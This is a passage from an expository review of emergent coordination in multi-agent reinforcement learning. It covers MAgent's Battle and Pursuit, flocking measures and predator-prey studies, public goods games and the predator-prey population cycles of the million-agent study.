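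According to the Farama Foundation's *Battle* page, coordination is difficult in this game because soldiers earn rewards only for their own performance. A soldier that draws enemy fire while its comrades attack from behind gets none of the reward for their kills. Battle does prevent one conflict within an army, because attacks on teammates don't register. Combined Arms has the same rewards but allows soldiers to attack their own side. They earn nothing for doing so and incur only the usual 0.1 penalty per attack, so a soldier stuck behind a teammate could in principle kill it for a total penalty well under 1 and then earn 5 for killing an enemy. Counting such attacks would be an easy way to find out how much soldiers act on anything beyond their own reward.

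### Coordination, cooperation and by-products

Two predators on opposite sides of an animal are coordinating, because their positions fit together. They are also cooperating if each earns more than it would alone. They can do both without taking any account of each other. Each may do what it would have done anyway and happen to benefit the other, in which case the cooperation is a by-product.

A predator would cooperate in a more demanding way if it passed the nearest free cell and went to the far side of the prey to fill a gap left by its teammates. It can learn this from individual reward because it gets its own tags once the trap is closed. Unless training goes wrong, individual reward can't produce strict altruism, which leaves the helper worse off.

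In their abstract, Zheng and colleagues say that MAgent makes it possible to observe social phenomena including communication languages, leadership and altruism. In their three demonstrations, predators enclose prey, foragers fight over food, and armies encircle each other, none of which is an example of those phenomena. Agents on the platform can move, turn and attack, so a language would have to consist of movements. The paper contains no measurements. It doesn't report how often enclosures formed, how many training runs produced them, or how untrained predators would have done.

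### Measuring cooperation

Measuring enclosure would require a definition that a computer can apply, such as prey having no legal move left. The researcher would then record the share of prey enclosed at each step, and compare the results for trained predators with those for scripted ones that walk to the nearest prey and tag it.

To test whether predators do better together, a researcher could vary the number of predators per prey animal and compare the reward per predator with what a lone predator earns. A gain would establish cooperation, but it could still be a by-product of each predator chasing prey without regard to the others. MAgent makes this fairly easy to check because teammates appear in separate channels of each agent's view, so one could train a second population with those channels blank. If it encloses prey as often as the first, the predators didn't need to see each other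 to do so. Blanking the channels only after training would be quicker but less reliable, because the predators' network has never received such input and might fail for that reason alone.

*Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018) proposes a more general measure based on convergent cross mapping, a method from ecology that tests whether one time series influences another. If predator A's movements influence predator B's, B's history contains traces of A's, and a researcher can partly reconstruct A's movements from it. The reconstruction improves with more data. In a predator-prey task that supposedly required teamwork, agents trained with a leading algorithm of the time performed well, but the method detected no coordination among them. High reward is therefore poor evidence of coordination, even in a task designed to require it.

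*Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces* (2018) defines collaboration as the amount of causal influence between agents' actions, regardless of how well the agents perform. Two predators that constantly get in each other's way would therefore count as collaborating closely. The paper also proposes adding this measure to the agents' training objective. Coordination would then be rewarded directly rather than emergent.

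A recent alternative is to build the choice to cooperate into the game and count how often agents take it. In *Complexity synchronization as a diagnostic and control principle for adaptive systems* (2026), two predators in continuous space chase one prey that moves twice as fast as they do. A cooperation rate measures how often both predators cooperate when they have a payoff to share. This measure is clear, but it covers only successful hunts in which at least one predator has decided to trust the other, so two predators that hardly ever catch anything could still score highly. The method also can't be carried over directly to MAgent's games, where agents have no "cooperate" action.

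### One reward, many behaviours

One trained group might not be representative, however carefully it is measured, because the same reward rule can lead to several different behaviours. Terry (2023), who had taken over MAgent's code, searched for these behaviours systematically in a doctoral thesis, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. For each environment, Terry set a minimum average reward, tried 150 to 400 configurations of the learning algorithm, and did ten new training runs with each of the 16 best. Terry then recorded five games of every policy that reached the minimum and sorted the videos by hand.

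In the thesis abstract, Terry claims over a hundred emergent behaviours in 12 systems, most of them previously unknown to the people who built the environments. The table of results adds up to 86, and many of those are the same behaviour in different versions of one game. Still, behaviour does vary between configurations. Among the environments with more than two behaviours, only one configuration in one game produced all the behaviours seen in that game. Terry concludes that scientific claims based on a single configuration are doubtful because other outcomes may have gone unnoticed, and the same doubt applies to the encirclements reported in 2017.

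The result closest to the games above comes from Pursuit, a gridworld in which eight agents hunt 30 randomly moving evaders on a 16 by 16 board. To catch an evader, the hunters must block all four cells around it, and each hunter responsible for the capture receives a reward of 5. Terry found that all eight hunters swept the board as a single pack in 42 cases. In 38 others, they split into groups, and a group that found an evader stayed with it until others arrived. Eleven configurations produced at least one of these styles, and eight of them produced both. The pack tended to catch evaders faster, but some of its members received no reward. A researcher who trained only once might have concluded that this reward rule produces just one of the two styles.

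Terry also provides a rare comparison of two population sizes under the same reward. Pistonball is a physics game, not a gridworld. A row of pistons moves up and down to roll a ball to the left, and every piston receives the same team reward, based on how far the ball has just rolled. With 5 pistons, the search found 9 behaviours, and with 20 it found 18. The lists have six in common. How often each behaviour occurred changed even more than the lists did:

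| Behaviour | 5 pistons | 20 pistons |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp: the pistons form one long slope | 340 (47%) | 78 (11%) |
| Wave: a moving hill pushes the ball | 125 (17%) | 108 (16%) |
| Tapping: short pushes just behind the ball | 100 (14%) | 36 (5%) |
| Rear push: pistons behind the ball extend gently | 73 (10%) | 0 |
| Multiramp: several slopes one after another | 0 | 210 (31%) |
| Ramp, then wave | 2 (under 1%) | 114 (17%) |
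| All behaviours, including those not shown | 722 | 683 |

There were only 160 training runs per version, so these figures presumably count recorded games.

Either the larger population or the longer row could explain the new behaviours, because adding pistons also lengthened the row. The ball is three pistons wide, so it has little distance to travel in a row of five, whereas a row of twenty leaves room for several slopes or a change of method halfway. Part of the difference may also be due to chance or settings. One behaviour, in which the pistons lift the ball and let it drop, appeared with 5 pistons and is missing from this list for 20, but it did appear with 20 when Terry restricted the pistons to moving up, moving down or staying still.

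The comparison also can't show whether the reward scales. With both 5 and 20 pistons, Terry kept only policies that reached an average reward of 90. Good policies therefore exist at both sizes, but a failure to scale would appear in the number of training runs that fell short, which the lists of behaviours don't include. The largest systems in the study had about twenty agents. Terry expected searches with hundreds or thousands to be far more interesting, but noted that they would need software to classify the behaviours, because sorting videos by hand is slow and subjective.

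## Flocking and aggregation without a reward for them

A computer can detect flocking from positions and headings alone. The standard definition goes back to Craig Reynolds, who in 1987 animated bird-like figures he called boids. *Emergent Escape-based Flocking Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Phan and colleagues, 2019) lists the three rules that each boid followed. A boid steers towards the average heading of its neighbours (alignment), towards their average position (cohesion), and away from neighbours that crowd it (separation). A group that stays together without a common direction has aggregated, but it isn't flocking.

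The usual measure of alignment is the order parameter

ψ = |v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N| / (N v)

where v₁ to v_N are the agents' velocities and v is the speed they all share. It equals 1 when everyone moves in the same direction. Random headings give about 0.89/√N on average, which is 0.28 for ten agents and 0.02 for 1,600. An order parameter of 0.3 is therefore unremarkable in a small group and clear evidence of alignment in a large one. Two flocks travelling in opposite directions can also cancel each other out, so some researchers compare each agent's heading with that of its nearest neighbour.

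Researchers usually measure cohesion by the average distance to the nearest neighbour. This also has a random baseline, about 1/(2√ρ) at density ρ, so putting four times as many agents into the same space halves the distance even if the agents don't gather. The Clark–Evans index divides the measured distance by this baseline. Values below 1 indicate clustering, and values above 1 mean the agents keep apart.

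All the experiments in this section take place in continuous space, not on a grid. They differ mainly in what they explicitly reward, which determines how much of the resulting flocking is emergent.

### Rewards for closeness and alignment

The most direct way to produce flocking is to write Reynolds's rules into the reward. Flocks trained this way may be useful, but they aren't emergent. In *Multi-Task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Skill Graphs* (2025), a robot loses reward for being too far from or too close to a neighbour, and for heading in a different direction from its neighbours. *Flocking Time and Graph Volume in Nonlinear Cucker-Smale Models with Dynamic Networks* (2026) describes a reward for every reduction in V, the variance of the agents' velocities, plus a bonus of 100 once V falls below 0.1. If all agents move at speed 1, V = 1 − ψ², so this rewards raising the order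 parameter ψ, and the agents get the bonus at ψ ≈ 0.95.

Langham-Lopez, Schmon and Cannon (2022), in *High Performance Simulation for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reward agents for closeness but not for alignment. An agent gains reward for each neighbour within its visual range, by an amount that depends on distance, and loses reward for collisions. They trained groups of 1,000 to 16,000 agents with one shared policy, by far the largest populations in this section. The full training run for 16,000 agents took about three and a half minutes on a data-centre graphics card, and training 5,000 agents on a laptop took about 16 minutes.

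These results are about speed. The paper includes a snapshot of the 5,000 agents but reports no order parameter or nearest-neighbour distance, so it is unclear how well any of the groups flocked.

The reward also changes with population size. An agent can see as far as a tenth of the world's width, and a circle of that radius covers about 3% of the area. If the agents are spread evenly, the circle contains about 31 others in a population of 1,000 and about 500 in a population of 16,000. The reward is a sum over neighbours, and collisions also increase with their number, so an agent that has learned nothing gets a total, positive or negative, that is roughly 16 times as large in the larger population. We therefore can't tell from average reward whether the larger group learned to flock better.

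### Rewards for keeping neighbours

Durve, Peruani and Celani (2019), in *Learning to flock through reinforcement*, gave agents a goal that doesn't involve direction. An agent receives a penalty of 1 whenever it has fewer neighbours within a distance of 1 than it had a step earlier. It perceives only the angle between its heading and the average heading of those neighbours, and responds by turning through one of a fixed set of angles. Each agent keeps its own table of Q-values and considers only the next step's penalty.

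A single learner was first placed among 200 agents programmed to align. At the start, it lost a neighbour on every other step, and by the end on about one step in ten. It learned the same turning rule that was programmed into the others, although it received no reward for imitating them. Groups of up to 200 learners, with no programmed agents among them, also learned this rule. With finer turning angles, they avoided losing neighbours on about 97% of steps.

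Agents with similar headings stay in contact longer because they separate more slowly. Agents move 0.5 per step, so two agents whose headings differ by 90° can drift apart by 0.7 per step and lose contact within two steps. With a 10° difference, they separate by less than 0.09 per step and stay in contact for more than ten steps.

However, these agents could learn little besides alignment. They couldn't see where their neighbours were, so they couldn't have learned cohesion or separation as Reynolds defined them. Durve and colleagues accordingly claim that alignment is the best strategy for agents that perceive only their neighbours' velocities. The square world also wraps around, so an agent leaving on the right re-enters on the left and the group can never disperse. Performance stayed about the same as the group grew, but this is weak evidence that the reward scales, because density was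 constant and the penalties were purely local.

Brambati, Celani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to flock in open space by avoiding collisions and staying together*, removed the wrap-around. On an unlimited plane, alignment alone does not hold a group together, because small errors in heading gradually spread it out. Their agents therefore choose how much to steer towards their neighbours and how much to copy their heading, based on the average distance d to those neighbours. The cost of a step is the change in

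L(d) = 1/d − 2/√d

which is lowest at d = 1, rises gently at larger distances and rises steeply as neighbours get very close. The formula doesn't contain headings at all.

The agents learned to align when they were close to their neighbours, and to combine alignment with attraction when they were farther away. To find out why they aligned, Brambati and colleagues shifted the cost curve so that it was lowest at distance zero. Agents trained with this cost still stayed together in a swarm, but without a common direction. Alignment thus depended on the penalty for crowding, which close neighbours can avoid by moving in parallel rather than towards each other.

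They also trained groups of different sizes with the same cost function, which is close to a proper test of reward scalability. When all agents updated one shared table of Q-values, the order parameter levelled off at about 0.94 in groups of up to 1,600, and density stayed constant. When each agent had its own table, the order parameter at 1,600 was only about 0.84 and the group partly lost its cohesion, because some agents hadn't encountered enough different distances to learn a good policy in the time available. The cost function was the same in both cases, so this failure to scale comes from the learning method. Changing the exploration and learning rate settings improved cohesion in the larger groups.

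The favourable result also needs qualifying, because each training episode lasted 20N steps. An agent in the group of 1,600 therefore had 16 times as much experience per episode as one in a group of 100, and the shared table received 256 times as many updates. The cost function may well scale to 1,600 agents, but with a number of updates per episode that grows with the square of the group size.

### Rewards for survival

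An agent rewarded only for staying alive must learn for itself whether other agents are useful. Hahn and colleagues tested this with a system called SELFish, in which ten prey and one predator moved in a wrap-around square 40 units wide. The prey received +1 for each step they survived and −1,000 for being caught. A caught prey also lost the rewards for the steps it would otherwise have survived. Each agent perceived the distance, direction and heading of the predator and of its nearest neighbours. The trained agents perceived five neighbours in the DQN version and one in a version that could turn by any angle.

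The predator followed a fixed program. If several prey were nearby, it picked one at random and followed it for a while. Otherwise, it headed for the closest one. It normally moved at the same speed as the prey but occasionally sprinted, because it could never have caught a fleeing agent at equal speed.

Hahn and colleagues trained only one agent at a time and copied its policy to all the others after each episode. The agents began to gather in groups even with ten present. The researchers then ran the trained policies with more agents, which tested policy transfer rather than reward scalability. With 40 agents in the same space, the learned agents formed groups similar in number and size to those of boids, but they were less well aligned and tended to quiver.

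Hahn and colleagues wrote a simple policy, TurnAway, that always turns directly away from the predator and ignores the other prey. Agents using it survived longer than agents using the learned policies, and the predator caught fewer of them for the time it spent hunting. The learned agents flocked even though fleeing separately would have earned them more of the only reward they received.

### Why agents may flock when fleeing earns more

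Hahn and colleagues suggest that the agents were stuck in a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. In a hypothetical flock of ten that loses a member every 100 steps, each agent survives for 1,000 steps on average. If all ten fled separately, the predator might need 200 steps per catch, and each agent would survive for 2,000. But an agent that leaves the flock on its own may more often be the only target in the predator's range. If it accounts for a fifth of all catches instead of a tenth, it survives for only 500 steps.

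The training procedure makes this trap hard to escape. During an episode, the nine other agents use the policy copied from the previous episode, so the learner finds what works best among nine agents that flock and never experiences all ten fleeing. It gains nothing from a change that helps only if everyone makes it at once, so that change never gets copied. If a change helps one agent at the expense of the rest, the learner adopts it, and copying then spreads it to everyone until the advantage disappears.

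Parameter sharing with individual rewards can have the same problem, because each training sample records the reward one agent received for an action given how the other agents were behaving at the time.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton described the same conflict between individual and group in his 1971 paper *Geometry for the selfish herd*. He imagined a predator that appears at a random place and takes the nearest animal. Each animal's risk then depends on its "domain of danger", the area that is closer to it than to any other animal. Suppose ten animals are evenly spaced around a ring 100 metres long, so each has a domain of 10 metres. If one of them moves to the middle of a gap between two others, its domain shrinks to 5 metres. The domains still add up to 100 metres, so the other nine grow by 5 metres in total. Every animal has a reason to squeeze in between others, and a tight herd forms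 even though the predator takes as many victims as before.

In SELFish, the predator caught more agents in total when they herded than when they followed TurnAway. The recordings suggest how this happened. When the predator approached, the swarm moved off together but left a few agents behind. Others broke away until one was isolated and the predator chased it. By the definition used for hunting predators, this flocking is coordination without cooperation, because the agents do worse than they would by ignoring each other.

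The equilibrium explanation is plausible, but Hahn and colleagues present it as an assumption to investigate further. Putting one TurnAway agent into a flock of agents with the learned policy would test it directly. If the TurnAway agent survives for less time than the others, flocking is at least stable against that alternative. If it survives longer, the learning algorithm failed to find a better policy. The DQN version was handicapped because it could turn by at most 90° per step and only in multiples of 45°, but TurnAway also beat the version that could choose any angle.

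They also compare flocking to defection in the prisoner's dilemma, where betraying one's partner is better whatever the partner does, but it isn't clear that the comparison fits. If a lone agent that seeks company among fleeing agents also does badly, then fleeing is an equilibrium too, and the game is more like the stag hunt. Agents that started out with TurnAway would then keep it. In a true prisoner's dilemma, they would drift back into a flock, and individual rewards for survival would lead to the worse outcome from any starting point.

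### Flocking without a programmed predator

Flocking in SELFish depended on a predator designed to be easy to distract. *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors* (Li, Li and Zhao, 2023) omits that distractibility and has three predators learn alongside ten prey. A predator receives +1 when it touches a prey animal, and the prey receives −1 but stays in the game. Each species shares one policy, and an agent perceives the positions and headings of at most six of its own kind and six of the other.

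Over 2,000 training episodes in a wrap-around square, the prey became more aligned and moved closer together. The alignment measure compares each agent's heading with its nearest neighbour's and gives 0.64 for random headings. Averaged over whole episodes, including the time before a flock forms, alignment rose from 0.65 to about 0.82. It reached about 0.96 late in an episode. The distance to the nearest neighbour fell from 22% to 19% of the largest possible distance, and to about 15% late in an episode.

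The starting value of 22% is the expected value for ten randomly placed prey, so these figures correspond to Clark–Evans values of roughly 0.85 and 0.67. Clustering was therefore moderate over whole episodes and stronger once a flock had formed.

Li and colleagues ran the trained policy with 50 prey to make the flocks easier to see. Fifty randomly placed prey would have a nearest-neighbour distance of only 10%, so the drop in that distance to 15% presumably comes from runs with ten prey. If so, the evidence for flocking among fifty is mostly visual.

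The control experiments are more convincing. Prey trained without predators did not become closer together or more aligned. Prey trained with predators kept aligning after the predators were gone, so they weren't just fleeing in the same direction. Flocking emerged slightly more slowly with one predator instead of three.

The title's claim that survival pressure is sufficient is slightly too strong. The reward also includes a penalty for accelerating and a larger one for turning, which the researchers describe as decorative. An agent that avoids unnecessary turns will stay on a shared heading for longer. The control without predators shows that the penalties alone don't produce flocking, but only a run without the penalties could show that survival pressure alone does.

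In *Reinforcement Learning Agents acquire Flocking and Symbiotic Behaviour in Simulated Ecosystems*, Sunehag, Liu and colleagues (2019) had already proposed that ordinary predator-prey pressure can lead to flocking if agents can sense and act only over a limited range. Their agents learned independently in ecosystems of several species, where partnerships between species could also develop. Li and colleagues nevertheless count this work among the earlier studies whose rewards or interaction rules favour swarming. They give the distractible predator as the reason for SELFish, but name no specific mechanism for Sunehag and colleagues' ecosystems.

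### What the prey respond to

In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) looked inside trained policies to find out whether members of a flock watch each other, as flocking suggests. Their predator-prey world has the same rewards as that of Li, Li and Zhao, who all worked on this later study too.

They first used SHAP, a method that divides a network's output among its inputs, and found that the position of the nearest predator influenced how a prey animal turned the most. They then retrained the prey without information about their neighbours' headings, using 20 random seeds, and the prey still aligned. When they removed relative positions instead, coordinated behaviour disappeared. Acceleration mattered little, since prey forced to accelerate at the maximum rate still formed compact groups.

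Mi and colleagues devised the Agent Response Map to see how individual turns produce a herd. They freeze the world at one moment and place a virtual prey animal, invisible to the other agents, at one point after another. The policy receives what the animal would observe at each point, and the map records how the animal would turn. Because the real agents never react to the virtual one, the map isolates the policy's response to a single situation.

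The maps contain a sharp edge along the boundary of the predators' Voronoi diagram, which divides space into regions according to which predator is nearest. Prey on either side of the boundary turn away from the nearest predator and therefore towards the boundary. Prey from all over the area converge on it and travel along it, which brings them close together and aligns them. When the predators moved, the prey followed the boundary, and after the predators stopped, the prey returned to it within 30 seconds. They stayed about half as far from the boundary as agents that followed three classic flocking models.

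This mechanism also fits some odd observations from SELFish. In a wrap-around world, a single predator can approach from several directions, so there are lines where a prey animal is equally far from it in two directions. Hahn and colleagues saw agents form lines and circulate where fleeing further would have brought them back towards the predator. When they fixed the predator in place, the agents gathered as far from it as possible. They took this as evidence of real swarming, but agents fleeing independently would probably gather there too, because a wrap-around square has only one point that is farthest from a given predator.

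If the explanation is right, much of this herding is a by-product of many agents avoiding the same predators. The experiments don't fully establish this, because removing relative positions seems to have hidden the predators as well as the other prey, and an agent that can't locate a predator can't flee from it. A better test would hide only the other prey during training. If the herd still formed, its members wouldn't need to see each other to herd. Prey still align when there are no predators, which suggests that they react to each other to some extent, but Mi and colleagues note that these prey don't draw closer together.

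### Rewards for finding food, or for surprise

*Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera and colleagues, 2026) removes the predators. In its main experiments, 25 or 50 agents search a wrap-around square, 50 units wide, for targets they cannot see. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each target it finds, and can collect the same target again later. After each step of length 1, it either continues straight or turns in a random direction. It sees only whether another agent is in a narrow cone in front of it, and whether that agent has just found a target. Each agent learns separately.

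With a short visual range, the agents searched as if they were alone and earned the same reward as a blind agent. Beyond a certain range, about 6 units in one typical setting, they switched strategy. They stayed in roughly the same area by turning at nearly every step until a successful agent came into view, then ran straight towards it. Reward per step rose sharply, and the Clark–Evans index fell below 1. Just before the switch, the index had been above 1 because agents tended to turn whenever they saw an unsuccessful neighbour, which spread them out.

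These results apply when a target disappears only for the agent that took it. The agents then benefit from being together, unlike those that flock in SELFish. Their grouping counts as cooperation, though as a by-product, because a successful agent reveals where food is without giving anything up.

In the competitive version, a collected target disappears temporarily for everyone. Following a successful agent is worthwhile only from far enough away that the target has returned by the time the follower arrives. Aggregation therefore began at substantially larger visual ranges.

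Muñoz-Gil and colleagues also trained populations of different sizes at constant density. As the population grew, the visual range at which aggregation began settled at about 6.2, and larger populations aggregated more reliably. Near that range, whether the same trained policies produced clusters depended on where the agents started, so a single recording could have shown either result. They trained new agents at each size, as a test of reward scalability requires, but they compared clustering across sizes, so the comparison doesn't show whether each agent still found as much food.

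Groups can form without any external reward. In *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, Lee, Wood and Wood (2021) trained agents in three-dimensional rooms. Each agent tried to predict how its actions would change its camera images and received an internal reward equal to its prediction error, which encouraged it to seek out whatever it could not yet predict. The agents first explored and then gathered in groups. The other agents were the least predictable part of the surroundings, particularly in the first experiment, where the room was an empty white cube. Groups also formed in more realistic surroundings, so the bare room can't be the whole explanation.

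### What the designers built in

None of these rewards for survival, food or surprise mentions a group, but the worlds contain other features that make grouping more likely. The studies that measured flocking or aggregation in two dimensions compare as follows:

| Study | Reward or cost | Agents in training | What an agent perceives of its own kind | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durve and colleagues | Cost for losing neighbours | Up to 200 | Average heading | Wrap-around |
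| Brambati and colleagues | Cost for being too far away or too close | Up to 1,600 | Positions and headings of adjacent agents | None (open plane) |
| Hahn and colleagues | Survival | 10 prey | Position and heading of the nearest one or five | Wrap-around |
| Li and colleagues | Avoiding predators, with costs for effort | 10 prey | Positions and headings of up to six | Wrap-around or walls |
| Muñoz-Gil and colleagues | Finding targets | 25 or 50 in the main runs | Whether one is in view, and whether it has just found a target | Wrap-around |

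Predator confusion is the most obvious of these features. In SELFish, the predator's program chooses at random among nearby prey, so a prey animal near others is less likely to become the target. Flocking was therefore a good response to a rule the designers had written. Li and colleagues show that prey can flock without such a rule. In one of their recordings, a learned predator slowed down and gave up when its target joined a flock. They interpret this as confusion that emerged through training, but they document it with two snapshots and don't count how often it happened.

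Flocking also weakened when Li and colleagues reduced visual range from the full size of the world to a third of it. The alignment measure fell from 0.82 to 0.75, and the nearest-neighbour distance rose from 19% to 20.5%. The implication for MAgent is unclear because a soldier in Battle sees less of its world but more agents. It sees 6 cells in each direction on a board 45 cells wide, a smaller share than any range Li and colleagues tested. But its window contains about 13 agents at the default density, whereas prey with the shortest range would see only about two others if they were evenly spread. Varying range and density separately would show which matters more.

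Wrap-around edges keep a group from dispersing and prevent predators from cornering it. Only the open-plane experiments show that learned flocking can hold a group together without such edges, and those agents were explicitly penalised for drifting apart. Walls change the behaviour in other ways. In the study by Li and colleagues, prey gathered along the walls when touching them carried no penalty, and circled in a vortex when it did. MAgent's boards have walls, so a low nearest-neighbour distance there could mean only that many agents have ended up at the edge.

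Moving these experiments to a grid would also change them in other ways. Soldiers in Battle have no heading, so a researcher would have to calculate the order parameter from their movements between steps. The engine also allows only one agent per cell, which keeps agents apart without penalising them. In the open-plane experiments, alignment developed because crowding was penalised, and it disappeared without that penalty. Agents on a grid might therefore cluster without aligning unless the designer also penalises collisions, which MAgent's reward language allows.

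## Shared catches, scarce food and other rewards that depend on numbers

In most of the flocking experiments, an agent's reward depended on what happened near it. When agents share a reward or compete for the same food, the value of an action also depends on how many other agents there are. Adding agents can then change the incentives even if the reward rule stays the same.

### Dividing a shared return

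The standard example is the public goods game, in which each agent decides whether to contribute 1 unit. The game multiplies each contribution by r and divides the result equally among all N agents, so a contributor gets back r/N from its own unit. With r = 5, a contributor in a group of 4 gets back 1.25, a profit of 0.25. A contributor in a group of 5 breaks even, and one in a group of 100 gets back 0.05, a loss of 0.95.

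If everyone contributes, each agent receives 5 in return for 1, whether the group has 4 members or 100, so full contribution is best for the group at every size. But in groups of more than five, each agent earns more by keeping its unit and collecting a share of what the others give.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the multiplier fixed at 2 in groups of 4 to 256, so a contribution returns 0.5 in the smallest groups and less than 0.01 in the largest. The players are short programs that large language models wrote when instructed to be either selfish or public-spirited. The study also simulates users who tend to copy whichever model and instruction earned more, once with groups of 4 and once with groups of 64. In the larger groups, selfish programs came to dominate and welfare ended up low. The division by N predicts this,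 though the result comes from imitation, not from agents learning from reward.

Another game has a threshold. Contributing costs 1, and everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes. A contribution changes the outcome only if it is the one that reaches the threshold. If the others each contribute with probability one half, the chance of this is 37.5% in a group of 4 and about 5% in a group of 256. A contribution's expected return therefore drops from 0.75 to 0.10, a smaller drop than in the public goods game.

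However, the threshold also makes it stable for exactly half the agents to contribute, whatever the size of the group. A contributor that stopped would save 1 but lose 2, and a non-contributor that started would give up 1 and gain nothing. This arrangement can therefore hold among 256 agents, although agents that begin by acting at random would have little chance of discovering it.

### Raising the reward or shrinking the group

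One way to fix the public goods game is to let r grow with N. With r = 1.25N, a contribution returns 1.25 to the contributor at any group size. But if everyone contributes, each agent receives 5 in a group of 4 and 125 in a group of 100. An agent that receives 125 per round loses far more by dying, so it may avoid risks that agents in the small group would take. The 1.25 from its own contribution is also harder to distinguish from the returns on 99 others. If the return is a physical resource in the simulated world, such as food, the designer may not be free to choose r.

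The alternative is to divide each contribution among a fixed number of neighbours. In groups of four with r = 5, the giver gets back 1.25 for each unit it contributes, however many groups there are. But no agent gains from helping anyone outside its group. If 100 agents need one flood wall around the whole board, 25 groups of four might each protect only their own area and push the water towards the next group.

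Experiments with the prisoner's dilemma give some support to local sharing. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) cites work in which cooperation emerged only when players interacted and learned in overlapping local neighbourhoods. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026), however, cooperation peaked at a neighbourhood size of about three or four and was lower in both smaller and larger neighbourhoods.

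*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares grids of 30 by 30, 40 by 40 and 50 by 50, which would hold 900 to 2,500 agents at one per cell. As the agents explored more, cooperation declined in nearly the same way on all three grids. This is expected if the agents play only against their neighbours, as is usual on such grids, because their incentives then don't depend on the size of the grid.

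The size of the group that shares an outcome can also have a different effect from the size of the population. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a collective-risk game, in which a group must contribute enough in total to avoid a loss. When the whole population formed a single group, imitation favoured the agents that contributed least. In a larger population with randomly mixed groups, it favoured agents that contributed exactly their fair share, provided the risk was moderate or high. This is probably because members of one group share the same fate, so the smallest contributor always earns the most. In a larger population, agents from groups that avoided the loss can earn more than agents from groups that didn't.

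Cooperation can decline as N grows even when agents don't have to divide a reward. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), agents learn to use reputations while playing a donation game in pairs, in which one agent gives up some reward so that the other gains more. Among populations of 10, 30 and 60 given the same amount of training, the larger ones cooperated less. The paper attributes this to reputations taking longer to settle in larger populations, because the average path between two agents in the contact network is longer (about 2.5 links for 30 agents and 3 for 60). Longer training might therefore close some of the gap.

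### Rules for sharing prey in the million-agent study

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017) combined a threshold with equal sharing in *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning*, a preprint that Zheng and colleagues cited when they introduced MAgent. The learning agents are predators on a square grid with obstacles and prey. A predator can move, rotate, stand still, join a group or leave one. When it joins, the environment places it in a random group within its view, where it stays until it chooses to leave.

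Each prey animal has a capture threshold k and a square capture area around it, whose size depends on a capture radius ρ. A group qualifies if at least k of its members are inside the area. If several groups qualify, the largest one wins, and its members share the prey equally.

Suppose a prey animal is worth 12 and capturing it takes at least k = 3 predators. If three predators catch it, they get 4 each. If two more join, the five get 2.4 each, because the animal is still worth only 12. Predators beyond the third don't increase the total catch, except perhaps by making it easier to get three into the capture area in time.

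Extra members help a group win prey from rivals. A group of three that meets a group of four beside the same animal gets nothing, but with two more members it would win and each member would get 2.4. The population as a whole gains nothing, because the same animal dies either way and the four rivals get nothing. For the original three, growing to five reduces each member's share of a win from 4 to 2.4, so it is worthwhile only if it multiplies their chance of winning by more than 4 / 2.4 ≈ 1.67, for example from 50% to over 83%.

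The three predators can't refuse a new member. A lone predator that sees them gains by joining whenever its expected share is more than it could catch alone, even if joining lowers everyone else's share. Groups can therefore grow beyond the size that is best for their members. The total number of predators on the map matters little, since groups compete only for nearby prey. Density matters more, because crowding brings more rivals to each animal and makes large groups more valuable.

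All predators train a single Q-network with two hidden layers of 32 units. It receives each predator's own view and a five-number identity embedding. Yang and colleagues discard each batch of experience after one time step instead of keeping a replay buffer. With thousands of predators in different situations, one step supplies varied samples, and none of them are out of date.

### Population cycles and the Lotka–Volterra equations

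In the first set of experiments, Yang and colleagues let the population sizes change. They started with 10,000 predators and 5,000 prey on a 1,000 by 1,000 cell map. A predator began with a health of 1 and lost 0.01 per step, so it starved after 100 steps without food. Prey reproduced at a rate of 0.006 in one run and 0.01 in another.

Both populations rose and fell in cycles, and the predators lagged behind the prey by a quarter of a cycle. When there were many predators, they ate most of the prey and then began to starve. The prey recovered once fewer predators were left.

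Biologists describe such cycles with the Lotka–Volterra equations. If p is the number of prey and q the number of predators, then

(1/p) dp/dt = α − βq

(1/q) dq/dt = δp − γ

The left-hand sides are growth rates per animal. Prey multiply at rate α when there are no predators, and each predator lowers that rate by β. Predators die off at rate γ without prey, and each prey animal raises their growth rate by δ. Neither population changes when q = α/β and p = γ/δ. From other starting points, the two populations cycle around these values indefinitely.

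Yang and colleagues fitted the equations to both runs:

| | Lower birth rate | Higher birth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prey birth rate in the simulation | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Fitted α | 0.0067 | 0.0086 |
| Fitted β | 3.75 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.57 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Fitted δ | 6.11 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.47 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Fitted γ | 0.001 | 0.0012 |
| Balance point, predators (α/β) | about 18,000 | about 24,000 |
| Balance point, prey (γ/δ) | about 1,600 | about 1,300 |

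By these figures, faster breeding among the prey leads to more predators but not more prey. The same result follows from the equations whenever only α rises.

The fit is fairly loose. The real birth rate rose by 67% between the runs, but the fitted rate rose by only 28%. With γ = 0.001, a predator population without prey would take almost 700 steps to halve, whereas an unfed predator with full health dies after 100. Food reserves may explain part of that gap, since predators in this world can eat without limit. Yang and colleagues compare the curves by eye and give no measure of how well they match.

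The researchers consider individual learning essential to the cycles. To test this, they moved predators trained at a birth rate of 0.006 to a world with a rate of 0.01 and switched learning off. The cycles disappeared, the prey multiplied exponentially, and the predators died out. When learning stayed on, the predators adapted after a while and the cycles continued. The researchers suggest that prey filled the free space on the map, so predators with the frozen policy could hardly form groups and starved even though prey were plentiful.

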